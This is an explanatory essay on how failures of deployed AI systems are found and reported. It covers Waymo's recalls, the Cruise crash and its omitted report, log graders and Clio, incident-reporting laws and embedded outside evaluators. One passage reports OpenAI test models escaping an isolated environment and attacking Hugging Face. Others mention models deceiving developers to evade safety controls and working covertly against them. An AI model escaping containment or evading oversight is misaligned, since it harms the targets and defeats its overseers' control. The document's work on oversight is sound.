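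Other companies are building vision-language-action models, which take in images and words and produce movements. In 2024 the British company Wayve presented LINGO-2, which drives and comments on its driving. Nvidia's Alpamayo-R1, from 2025, generates written reasoning along with a planned path. Such explanations could help investigators, but a model can generate a sensible explanation that has little to do with what caused the movement.

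A chat assistant in a car is a separate application from the driving system. Tesla, for example, has put the chatbot Grok in its cars. If Grok invents a restaurant, that is an ordinary chatbot failure and is not evidence about whether the car will stop for a pedestrian.

Waymo's driving system draws on a general-purpose model but is used only for driving. Its record is strong evidence about how a company can expand the conditions in which a system that learns from data operates, but weaker evidence about how a language model would behave if it directly controlled a car or a care robot. The recall filings also describe what the cars did without identifying which model was responsible.

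### Restriction or repair

When a failure appears, Waymo can restrict the domain, for example by keeping its cars off freeways. It can also repair the driving system so that the cars can handle the situation. A restriction takes effect quickly, but the company loses business and stops collecting evidence about how its cars perform without drivers in the place they have left. If Waymo repairs the system and keeps the service running, the safety of passengers and everyone nearby depends on whether the repair worked.

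Waymo used both in the five recalls it filed between December 2025 and November 2026.

| Recall | Vehicles | Restriction | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stopped school buses, December 2025 | 3,067 | None | Software update, 5–17 November 2025 |
| Flooded fast roads, May 2026 | 3,791 | Weather controls and map changes from 20 April | In development at filing |
| Freeway construction zones, June 2026 | 3,871 | Limits on freeway driving from 19 May, easing from 25 June | Software update, 16–29 June |
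| Closed freeway lanes, November 2026 | 4,488 | No driverless freeway rides from 11 November | In development at filing |
| Police hand signals, November 2026 | 4,488 | None reported | Updates from mid-September to 6 November |

### Stopped school buses

In the United States, drivers must generally stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights and extending its stop sign. Waymo's software also had a feature to keep its cars out of the way of "priority vehicles", including school buses. Stopping for a bus and keeping out of its way came into conflict after Waymo released software in August 2025 that changed how the system predicted other road users' behaviour.

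Waymo explains the fault in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). A car would stop for the bus, calculate that it might be blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drive on to clear the way. The feature had existed before, but it caused this behaviour only in combination with the new predictions. As with OpenAI's flattering update, a developer that tested each change separately could have missed the problem.

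On 22 September 2025, Waymo's monitoring caught the first known case of one of its cars driving around a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of media reports, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Waymo began rolling out a repair on 5 November. Authorities in Texas had asked Waymo to suspend service in school districts, but it refused because it believed the software changes were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Waymo told NHTSA that it knew of 12 related traffic citations and no collisions.

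The Austin school district listed 19 violations, and BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars* reports that at least five came after Waymo had told the district about a software fix. Another happened in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still extended.

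That account comes from *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a federal agency that investigates accidents. It is preliminary, but it reveals a weakness that a better prediction program would not fix, because the person Waymo used as a fallback made the mistake. Five other vehicles also passed the bus while it was stopped, so matching local drivers would be a very low standard here.

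In November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query covering 2,895 vehicles to assess whether the 2025 repair was adequate. Most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026). NHTSA has kept the total number of incidents confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026) and has not concluded that the repair failed.

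The missing total matters because the repair could have partly worked even if most of the violations came after it. Suppose there were 10 violations in the two months before the repair and 15 in the six months after. The monthly rate would have fallen from 5 to 2.5. The fleet may also have grown, so the rate per encounter with a school bus could have fallen further. The inquiry did establish that the repair did not end the violations.

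Waymo says it has made significant improvements and has received no citations since March 2026. That is encouraging, but the period includes the summer holidays, when far fewer school buses run. A car can also pass a bus illegally without anyone issuing a citation. A count of how many stopped buses the cars met and how many they passed would be much better evidence.

### A flooded road in San Antonio

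On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo car came to a flooded road with a speed limit of 40 miles per hour. Its system detected water that might be too deep to cross, but the car slowed down and kept going. The flood swept it away, Engadget reports.

Waymo restricted its domain the same day. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that the company used weather controls and new maps to keep cars off fast roads when and where flooding was more likely. The recall covered the fifth and sixth generations of the driving system, so the fault persisted in the newer one.

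This kind of restriction is harder to enforce than a ban on freeways, because a map can identify every freeway but a dry road can flood within an hour. The company has to predict flooding early enough to keep cars away, and if the forecast is wrong, the car still relies on a driving system that may not stop. In May Waymo paused service in Georgia and Texas because its cars were entering flooded streets, according to CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* (2026). That suggests the April restriction was not enough by itself.

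Waymo said in its May filing that it was still developing a final repair. NHTSA (2026) replied that the company would have to amend the filing to describe the repair. A restriction can protect people while engineers develop it, but does not correct the car's failure to stop at deep water.

### Closed freeway lanes

Waymo's freeway failures began in Phoenix, where one car drove past a ramp closure sign into a planned construction zone on 11 April 2026 and five did so on 19 April. The company restricted freeway driving until it had improved its awareness of closures. On 18 May seven cars entered closed lanes in the San Francisco Bay Area by driving between the cones, and Waymo restricted freeway driving again.

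Such an error could frighten a passenger even without a crash. Elliot Slade, who was riding with his fiancée, told CBS News that the car sped up among construction signs and lights, with police in the distance. He recalled telling her, "We're going to die right here in the Waymo." The car eventually left the freeway and stopped in a residential area.

All 13 entries happened on three dates. The mistakes were not independent, because cars with the same software will often respond to the same closure in the same way, whereas one human driver may correctly read a sign that another misread. A company that finds one driverless car in a closed lane therefore needs to warn or divert the others within minutes, before it has worked out the cause.

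Waymo gave two causes in the first version of NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), filed on 17 June. The software sometimes failed to recognise the construction zone, and sometimes gave too much weight to avoiding other freeway hazards, which made it treat a closed lane as the better choice. According to Waymo's amended version of 2 July, the new software was meant to recognise construction zones better, rank them properly against other hazards, and slow the car if it detected that it might be inside one. Waymo also improved its handling of planned closures and gave remote assistants more ability to help. Cars began returning to freeways on 25 June, and Waymo had updated all of them by 29 June.

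In August Waymo expanded its service area across Sacramento, the Bay Area and San Diego (Engadget, *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides*, 2026). The failures returned in the autumn. The next recall filing lists eight entries into closed freeway lanes between 1 October and 6 November and three more on 9 November (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). Waymo had updated its software on 6 November to reduce its cars' exposure to closed lanes. The last three entries came three days later (Wilkins, *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles*, 2026).

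California's Department of Motor Vehicles banned Waymo's driverless cars from freeways on 11 November. It cited three cars that had entered a construction zone near Burlingame and another that had tried to pass police vehicles slowing traffic on Interstate 280. *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (Kelety, 2026) dates those incidents to 5 and 6 November. Waymo also stopped freeway rides in its other markets but continued testing with specialists at the wheel, so its freeway programme was back at its first step.

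Waymo filed a new recall on 19 November for much the same failure as in June. The June recall covered construction zones and only the fifth-generation system, while the new one covers closed freeway lanes more generally and includes the sixth generation. The DMV said the new incidents came after corrective actions and despite an earlier restriction. Waymo changed its closure handling in April, its driving software in June and its exposure to closed lanes in November, and more cars entered closed lanes after each change.

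The June repair may still have prevented many entries, but nobody outside Waymo can tell without knowing how many closures its cars met before and after the repair. But the instruction to slow down worked only if the car detected that it might be in a construction zone. The improved response to emergency vehicles depended on the same detection, so it may not have applied when police slowed traffic on an open stretch of Interstate 280.

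By contrast, the ban on freeway rides works almost by definition, since a car that stays off freeways cannot enter a closed freeway lane. Waymo said it was still working on a repair, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control* (2026). To return to freeways in California, it must convince the DMV that its cars can detect and respond to construction zones and emergency vehicles. Past experience suggests the DMV should ask for results from many different closures, including ones that engineers did not use to build the repair. Signs at a ramp, a gap between cones and a line of police cars can all mark a closure, but a system can learn to recognize one without the others.

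### An officer hidden from view

Waymo filed its other November recall after a crash on 8 May 2026 at a junction where police were directing traffic. An officer signalled a Waymo to stop, and it did. When passing traffic hid the officer and the junction looked clear, the car moved forward and hit a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction, according to AutoSpies' *Waymo Recalls Its ENTIRE Robotaxi Fleet* (2026). A human driver would normally assume that the officer was still there and the order still applied.

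Waymo finished updating its cars on 6 November, before it filed the recall. There are no public figures on whether the update works, and a month without a reported repeat would prove little because most junctions have no police officer directing traffic. A useful test would put an officer in front of the car, hide the officer for different lengths of time, and count how often the car moves before it has permission.

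In this case, as in several of the others, the car had detected the danger. Cars stopped for the officer, slowed for the flood and initially stopped for school buses. They failed when their software gave more weight to another aim or stopped acting on something it had already detected. Better cameras would help with a missed ramp sign, but they would not determine whether a car should risk blocking a bus. One reason companies hope general-purpose models will help with such decisions is that these models have learned something about police officers and school buses from text as well as from driving.

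### Safer on average

Despite Waymo's recalls, there is strong evidence that its cars cause less harm than human drivers. The peer-reviewed study *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks at 56.7 Million Miles* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025, *Traffic Injury Prevention*) analysed the company's driving without anyone at the wheel up to January 2025. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians than expected for human drivers over the same distance, 82% fewer that injured cyclists, and 96% fewer injury crashes between vehicles at junctions. They also had 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious or fatal injuries, but that estimate is much less certain because there were few such crashes.

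The researchers based the figures for human drivers on police-reported crashes in the areas where Waymo operated. They adjusted for injuries that people never reported to the police, and for Waymo driving more in some parts of a city than others. This makes the comparison much fairer than one with the national average. The researchers worked for Waymo, but peer review and the use of public crash reports reduce the concern about bias. A more important limit is that the data ended ten months before Waymo began offering the public rides on California's freeways, so the study cannot show that its cars are safer than human drivers on freeways.

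Waymo later reported even better figures, claiming 91% fewer serious crashes than human drivers in late 2025 and 95% fewer by autumn 2026. These are company estimates, but the claimed reduction grew during the year when its cars were passing school buses and driving into closed lanes.

Both can be true. If *w* is the share of driving that takes place in each situation and *r* is the rate of injury crashes there, the overall rate *R* is

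*R* = *w*₁*r*₁ + *w*₂*r*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*r*ₙ

A situation that makes up a tiny share of driving has little effect on the total, even if the system handles it badly.

Suppose that, outside closed lanes, human drivers have 40 injury crashes in ten million miles and a driverless fleet has eight. Over that distance, the fleet also meets 100 closed lanes, one every 100,000 miles, and enters ten of them. If one entry in 20 injures somebody, that adds half a crash on average, and the fleet still has 79% fewer injury crashes than the human drivers. But if human drivers enter only one closed lane in 1,000, a driverless car approaching a lane closed for road workers is 100 times as likely as a human driver to enter it.

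Removing the fault completely would lower this fleet's crash total by only about 6%, so the overall crash rate would barely change even if a repair succeeded. Developers need a separate failure rate for each dangerous situation, such as failures per closure or per stopped bus encountered.

Crash statistics also leave out violations that happen to injure nobody. None of the eleven closed-lane entries that Waymo reported in November involved a collision. Even if the entries were independent, eleven without a collision would rule out, at 95% confidence, only a collision rate above about 24% per entry. Several of the cars entered on the same day, so the evidence is weaker than that.

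Conversely, a collision need not be a sign of bad driving. On 23 January 2026, a child ran into the road from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica and was hit by a Waymo, suffering minor injuries, according to NHTSA (2026). Motor1's *Waymo Is Facing A Major Recall* (2026) reports that Waymo says its car braked from 17 miles per hour to under six before contact. At that speed, the car would have had at most about an eighth of its original kinetic energy. Waymo argues that an attentive human would have hit the child harder. NHTSA opened an investigation, which can also consider whether the car should have been going more slowly on such a crowded street before the child appeared.

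Supporters of driverless cars can argue that a ban may cause harm, because some passengers will travel with human drivers who crash more often. This is a good argument against taking Waymo off city streets, where the evidence favours it. It is much weaker for freeways, where the peer-reviewed comparison provides little evidence and the cars have repeatedly entered places where people work on foot. California's ban fits that evidence well because it applies only to the part of the domain where the failures occurred.

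### Tesla's different order

Waymo removed the human driver in a few places and then expanded to more. Tesla has mostly done the reverse, selling customers driving software for use over a very wide area but requiring them to watch the road and take over when necessary. In June 2025, after it had allowed the software onto most kinds of road, it started reducing supervision by launching a taxi service in Austin with an employee in the passenger seat.

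Tesla's approach exposes the software to more roads and weather early on. But when a customer grabs the wheel to avoid a crash, Tesla loses the clearest evidence of what the software would have done. As with 1X's remotely operated robots, good results under supervision do not by themselves show that the system is safe without it. Supervision also does not catch everything. BGR notes that 58 incident reports prompted an NHTSA investigation into Tesla's self-driving technology.

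In 2026 Tesla launched the Cybercab, a taxi designed without a steering wheel or pedals, in Austin. The Los Angeles Times reports that NHTSA opened an investigation into it one day later. An investigation that early provides almost no evidence of how often the vehicle fails. But because the Cybercab has no steering wheel, Tesla cannot respond to failures as Waymo could when its cars failed on freeways, by putting specialists back behind the wheel and continuing to test there.

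## How failures are found and reported

The public knows about Waymo cars entering closed lanes largely because the company had to file recall notices. Bad advice from a talking doll can go unreported much more easily. Suppose a widow's doll agrees that she can stop taking her blood pressure tablets. Two weeks later, her daughter finds the full box, asks what happened and writes to the company that made the doll.

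Someone there has to triage the failure, which means deciding how serious it is, how often it might happen and what caused it. The doll may have misheard her, the company may have told the model to be agreeable, or the model may have given dangerous advice despite sensible instructions. Staff will try to reproduce the reply, but a language model can answer the same question differently each time, and its developer may have updated it since. If they succeed, an engineer writes an internal report and a lawyer checks whether the company must notify a regulator. The company or the regulator may eventually publish something about the failure.

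Failures can be lost at every step between a dangerous reply and an official report. In a hypothetical case, if users complain about one dangerous reply in ten, half the complaints contain enough detail to investigate, staff can reproduce half of those, and the law requires notice of one in five, regulators will hear about one dangerous reply in 200. Official reports would come close to the true number only if all these shares were very high.

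### What each channel misses

Complaints are the best way to find failures that no engineer has thought of, but users have to notice that something is wrong before they can complain. The widow was happy with her doll's answer, and her case came to light only because somebody else counted the tablets. Many people similarly liked ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025.

A company can also have a second model, called a grader, read its logs and flag bad replies. The grader covers conversations that nobody complained about, but it finds only the kinds of failure that someone has described to it. When a failure is rare, false alarms can also far outnumber real ones. If 100 in a million conversations contain a dangerous reply, a grader that catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will produce 95 real alarms and about 10,000 false ones. People then have to read all the flagged conversations,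 even though fewer than one in 100 contains a dangerous reply. A grader set to flag fewer conversations would save them work but miss more dangerous replies.

Reading private conversations on that scale is also intrusive. Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, built a system called Clio to study usage without staff reading the chats. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a paper on extracting private information from such systems, describes how it works. A model first writes a short description of each conversation, such as what the user asked for, and leaves out personal details. Software groups similar descriptions, and a model summarises each group. Clio then discards groups with too few conversations or users (for example, fewer than 50 conversations), and another model scores each remaining summary from 1 to 5 for privacy.

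Clio is good at finding patterns that aren't visible in any single conversation. Anthropic said in 2024 that Clio had helped expose a network of accounts producing spam for search engines, although none of the conversations broke the rules individually. The minimum group size makes Clio much worse at finding rare failures. If one conversation in 100,000 goes wrong in a particular way, a sample of a million will contain about ten, and Clio will discard them even if it puts all of them in one group. It probably won't group them together if it sorts by what users requested, because the widow's conversation will be grouped with thousands of harmless questions about medicines.

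Anthropic's paper *Clio* (2024) acknowledges that personal details could slip through if several safeguards fail together, and that a summary could reveal something sensitive about a whole community. Google researchers proposed a stricter successor, Urania, in 2025. It uses differential privacy, which mathematically limits how much any one conversation can change the published result. This protects individual users, but it also means that a single conversation can never show up in the findings on its own.

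Outside testers can look for weaknesses that ordinary users would never trigger. In 2025 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, found two security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, a product that OpenAI had already released. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), the testers first thought the flaws were useless to an attacker, but then combined them with another technique to create an attack that worked about half the time. Testers have limited time, however, and look where they already suspect trouble, as the consumer group that bought the Kumma teddy bear did.

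A regulator can demand records that nobody else can see, but it usually has to learn of a problem first. NHTSA checks companies' crash reports against police reports, news stories and drivers' complaints.

A company with two channels can estimate how much both of them miss. Let complaints reveal *a* failures and log grading *b*, with *m* found by both, and let *N* be the unknown total. If the channels are independent, the grader should catch the same share of the failures people complained about as it does of all failures:

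*m*/*a* = *b*/*N*, so *N* = *ab*/*m*

With 40 failures from complaints, 60 from grading and 12 in common, *N* is 200. The company has found 88 different failures and missed about 112. The true total is probably higher, because users and the grader are both likely to flag an outrageous reply and to miss a subtly wrong one.

### The maker sees the failure, the developer could repair it

The doll's maker can change the instructions it gives the model or add a filter for talk about medication, but it cannot retrain the model. The developer could, and every other product built on the model would benefit, but the developer may never hear about the widow. It may have received the text of her conversation without knowing that she was 81 or that she stopped taking her tablets. The developer has agreed not to store some business customers' conversations, and if the maker downloaded the model, the developer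 receives nothing.

Suppose a model gives a certain dangerous reply once in 20,000 conversations, and 50 companies each use it for 20,000 conversations a month. Each company will see one case a month on average, and in any given month more than a third will see none. A manager who sees one odd reply will probably put it down to chance. The developer would see about 50 across all the companies and know that the model had a fault.

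The maker also has reasons to keep quiet. Reporting a failure might lead customers to sue or the developer to suspend the maker's account, as OpenAI did with Kumma's maker. It would help if developers promised not to suspend a maker for a failure it reports promptly, provided that the maker also limits the product until it is fixed. Developers who sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models agree to tell businesses and users how to report serious incidents to them directly, but the code cannot make a product maker, such as a doll company, report them.

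### What the law requires

| Rule | Who reports | What triggers a report | Deadline | What becomes public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US crash-reporting order, amended in 2025 | Named makers and operators of automated and driver-assistance systems | A crash with a death, a hospital trip, an airbag deployment or a struck pedestrian or cyclist; for automated vehicles, also a tow-away or certain property damage | 5 days; the 15th of the next month for lesser crashes | Crash data, updated monthly, without personal details or trade secrets |
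| US vehicle recalls | Manufacturers | A safety defect the manufacturer has identified | 5 working days | The defect notice and the remedy |
| US medical-device reports | Manufacturers, importers, hospitals and similar facilities | A death, a serious injury or, for manufacturers, a malfunction that could cause one if it recurred | Usually 30 days for manufacturers, or 5 working days for urgent remedies; 10 working days for hospitals | Most reports, without patients' names |
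| EU AI Act, Article 73 (postponed) | Providers of high-risk AI systems | A death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of fundamental rights | 15 days; 10 for a death; 2 for infrastructure or a widespread breach | Nothing automatically |
| EU code for general-purpose models | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | A similar list, plus serious cybersecurity breaches | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | Nothing automatically |
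| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | A "critical safety incident" | 15 days; 24 hours if there is imminent danger to life | Anonymised yearly summaries, due from 2027 |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 1 January 2027) | Developers of the most computationally intensive models | A "critical safety incident" | 72 hours; 24 hours in urgent cases | Reports exempt from the public-records law |

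The US crash order is the most developed of the rules written for AI. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) says the order currently covers 106 companies, and NHTSA expects about 9,600 reports and updates a year. A company's duty to report starts when it receives an allegation of a crash from any source, even if it hasn't checked the facts. The order covers crashes in which the driving system was on at any point in the 30 seconds before impact, so a company can't leave out a crash because the software handed control back to the driver just beforehand.

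But the order covers only physical impacts. When a Waymo drives past a stopped school bus or into a closed lane without hitting anything, the company doesn't have to file a crash report. Those failures became public through citations, investigations and recall notices. NHTSA declined a request to collect near misses because it would make extra work for companies. The medical-device rule is better here, since a manufacturer must report a malfunction that hurt nobody if it could kill someone next time.

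The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk systems. One reason, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act*, is a lack of technical standards, the first of which appeared only in October 2026. The rules will now apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems, such as those used in recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices and toys, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act* (2026). Article 73's reporting duty covers only high-risk systems, so in practice it is delayed too. Once the duty applies, *Article 73* will let a company send an incomplete first report and follow it with a full one.

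National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) confirms that the reporting duties for general-purpose models remain on their original timetable. Article 55 of the EU AI Act requires developers of the models with the greatest potential for widespread harm to report serious incidents, and the code of practice sets out how its signatories will do so. They follow the first report with updates every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident, a schedule that act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* also describes. A company that follows it would have to report both what had gone wrong and what it had repaired.

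The American state laws focus on catastrophes. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply to developers who train a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026) lists California's reporting triggers, which include theft of a model's weights, loss of control that causes death or injury, and a model that deceives its developer to get around safety controls. A separate trigger covers harm from a "catastrophic risk", which in both states means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over a billion dollars in damage, from one incident. The teenagers' deaths described in the lawsuits against OpenAI would fit these definitions poorly even if the families proved all their claims, because each case involves one person and no loss of control over the chatbot. The EU code does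 cover a single death that a model indirectly caused.

In July 2026, two models that OpenAI was testing in an isolated environment broke out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. California sued OpenAI on 16 November. According to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026), the state's complaint says OpenAI had told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. OpenAI replied that every major lab has found the same problem, CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* reports. An escape that injures nobody does not count as a loss of control under California's reporting rules, although it might be reportable if the model deceived its developer. The public learned of the 80 occasions from the lawsuit and would have had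 no right to see an incident report about them.

*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a study of how to implement SB 53, concludes that California still needs to ensure that the government gets enough information about serious incidents. Lowering the reporting threshold would be a good first step. If the state hears only about catastrophes, it will get very few reports, and they will come too late to show it which smaller failures came first.

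### The Cruise collision

A short deadline achieves little if the report omits the main fact. On the night of 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi braked hard, ran into her and stopped. It then started to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

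Cruise had programmed its cars to move out of traffic after some kinds of collision. Quinn Emanuel, the law firm that investigated for Cruise and General Motors, reported in January 2024 that the car's software had misclassified the impact as a side collision. The software had also lost track of where the woman was. A human driver who had just hit somebody would normally stay put until they knew where the person was.

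By the morning after the crash, more than 100 Cruise employees knew that the company's car had dragged a pedestrian. Cruise began meeting city, state and federal officials that morning, and its staff planned to play the full video without explaining it. Poor internet connections interrupted the video in some of the meetings, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging aloud. Cruise told reporters only that a human driver had caused the accident and that the Cruise car had braked. The company's first two written reports to NHTSA, due one day and ten days after the crash, also omitted the dragging.

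California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The department said it had learned of the dragging from another agency, while Cruise said it had shown the department the whole video. Two days later Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country. In November it recalled 950 cars to change how they respond after a collision, and its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. The company then laid off about a quarter of its staff.

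In September 2024 Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA $1.5 million and accept closer supervision as a penalty for the reports. That November it admitted giving the government a false report to influence an investigation and accepted a $500,000 criminal fine. Quinn Emanuel had found no evidence that Cruise's leaders set out to deceive regulators, and blamed poor leadership, mistakes in judgement and an "us versus them" attitude towards officials. General Motors stopped funding the taxi business in December 2024, citing the cost and the competition, so the collision was not the only reason Cruise ended.

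Cruise's first report left out that its taxi had dragged the person it hit, which was the detail that pointed to a defect. An engineer who read the report would have concluded that another driver was at fault and that the taxi had reacted well. If the report had included the dragging, the same engineer would have asked whether driverless cars, including those of Cruise's competitors, move off after hitting someone.

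NHTSA has since dropped the one-day report and now gives companies five days. The extra time may produce better reports, but it would not have helped here, since Cruise's ten-day report had the same omission. NHTSA has also rejected proposals for independent verification of each report, saying that it would delay the information and that the agency investigates suspicious cases itself. That is reasonable for thousands of minor crashes. For the few in which a vehicle seriously injures someone, regulators could require the complete video and sensor record with the first report, so that they would not have to rely on the company's summary.

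### Counts without the amount of use

The AI Incident Database, which began in 2020, is a searchable public collection of news stories about harm or near harm involving AI. Volunteers and editors gather the stories and group those about the same event. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that automatically finds incidents in the news. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents*, the EU wants its incident reports to match the OECD's format, which would make the two sets of reports easier to combine.

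These collections show what kinds of failure have happened, and a developer planning a companion for children could learn a lot from them in an afternoon. They rarely contain the model's version, its instructions or the full conversation, so an engineer often cannot reproduce the failure. They mostly cover failures that reach the news, such as those that lead to a lawsuit against a famous American company, and almost certainly omit cases like a Korean widow missing her tablets.

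They also cannot show how often failures happen. Let *E* be the amount of use, *r* the rate of failure per use and *q* the share of failures that somebody reports. The number of reports is then

*k* = *E* × *r* × *q*

A rise in *k* may come from any of the three, and the count alone doesn't show which. Stanford University's AI Index for 2025 counted 233 incidents in the database for 2024, 56% more than the year before. Over roughly the same period, the number of people using ChatGPT each week grew from 100 million to 300 million. If all AI use had also tripled and *q* had stayed the same, the rate of failure would have fallen by almost half while the count rose. If journalists had instead reported a smaller share of failures, the rate might have risen.

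Crash reports have the same limit. NHTSA expects about 5,400 reports a year about fully automated vehicles and 3,700 about driver-assistance systems, even though far more cars have driver assistance. Part of the reason is that companies must also report less serious crashes when the vehicle is fully automated. Automated vehicles also record and transmit more data, so their makers find out about more of their crashes. The number of reports can therefore make a company with good sensors and honest staff look worse than one with neither.

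NHTSA refuses to require mileage in its crash-reporting order. It says the order is meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies, and that it can ask for mileage during an investigation. This is enough for NHTSA because one alarming crash can justify an inquiry whatever the crash rate. But cities need the rate to decide whether to admit a service, and the company already knows how far its cars have driven. The US Food and Drug Administration similarly warns that its medical-device reports cannot establish how often a problem occurs. An AI developer could publish the number of conversations, split by product and type of user, without revealing any individual failure.

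### A common form for reporting flaws

An outsider who finds a dangerous weakness in a chatbot may have nowhere suitable to report it. Companies have long run programmes that pay for reports of security holes, but these may not cover a model that encourages self-harm. A researcher who deliberately provokes such behaviour may also lose their account for breaking the company's rules. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2025) proposes three changes, borrowed largely from software security.

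Researchers would report flaws on a standard form that lists the system and its version, steps to reproduce the flaw, the people it could affect, and how serious and common it seems. Developers would accept reports about any kind of flaw and promise not to suspend or sue people who follow published rules for testing. A coordinating centre would pass each report to everyone concerned, because a trick that works on one company's model often works on others. If the widow's daughter, or a researcher she consulted, filed such a report, the centre could send it to the doll's maker, the model's developer and the makers of other companions that use the same model.

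This would close much of the gap between makers and developers and catch a weakness before anyone is hurt, whereas most of the laws above apply only after harm has occurred. The harder problem is the volume of reports. In January 2026 the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, ended their cash rewards for security reports after a flood of worthless ones written by AI. A model's flaws are also less clear-cut than a security hole. If one reply in 5,000 is bad, the developer may run the reporter's steps 100 times, see nothing wrong and close the case. The form should record how many times the reporter tried the steps and how many of those tries produced a bad reply.

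### Outside evaluators inside the companies

Users and independent researchers can report only on products they can access. After the Hugging Face attack, Anthropic and OpenAI promised in September 2026 to let outside evaluators work inside the companies, where they could also see unreleased models.

Anthropic announced its arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, on 15 October. Six METR employees received company computers, office space and roughly the access Anthropic's risk assessors have. NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push* reports that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. It can demand narrow redactions, but METR may challenge these publicly without revealing the redacted material. According to NDTV, METR cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or the model's architecture, while CNA's *Anthropic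 grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* lists similar subjects as ones Anthropic can redact. This difference matters because an evaluator who has seen the redacted material can judge whether it changes the conclusion.

METR has the most freedom of Anthropic's evaluators. SecureBio, which reviews the company's work on biological and chemical weapons, is in the lowest of three tiers and needs approval to publish. Anthropic may move SecureBio to a higher tier after its review, so SecureBio has a reason to soften its criticism if it wants to move up.

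OpenAI followed on 16 November with four assessors. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to study whether models work covertly against their developers and whether OpenAI would notice. METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Transluce is checking the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests, and Goodfire is studying what happens inside models during training. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* says Goodfire's main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, which makes its work closer to consultancy than an audit.

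Critics say this falls short of the "employee-like access" promised by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, points out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to staff. OpenAI replies that no standards for such work exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that they can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list.

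Apollo and Transluce face limits on what they can publish about their work with OpenAI. Under Apollo's terms, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unflattering. Apollo cannot publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it some other way. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can say so. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

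The Cruise case shows why the rule about employees matters. The dragging was common knowledge in the company within hours, so an evaluator working in the building would probably have heard about it. Under Apollo's terms, that evaluator would have needed Cruise's confirmation or a copy of the video to report it. Apollo's right to report a refusal is a real safeguard, but readers would learn only that something was missing.

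Generous access can give investigators more material than they can read. Two METR employees and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face attack. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), they relied heavily on AI agents to go through the records, and one of the three, Ryan Greenblatt, later said that the agents' analyses were often wrong or overconfident. More time and people would have helped them as much as more documents.

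### The case for secrecy, and the reply

Companies have sensible reasons to keep some of this private. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* reports that Anthropic and OpenAI feared that embedded evaluators might carry trade secrets to rivals. Conversation logs contain some of the most private things people write. Attackers can also learn how to exploit an unrepaired flaw from a detailed account of it. And people may be franker when they know their words will not appear in a newspaper. US aviation relies on this. Pilots report their own mistakes to a programme run by NASA, which removes names before publishing anything, and in return they usually escape a penalty.

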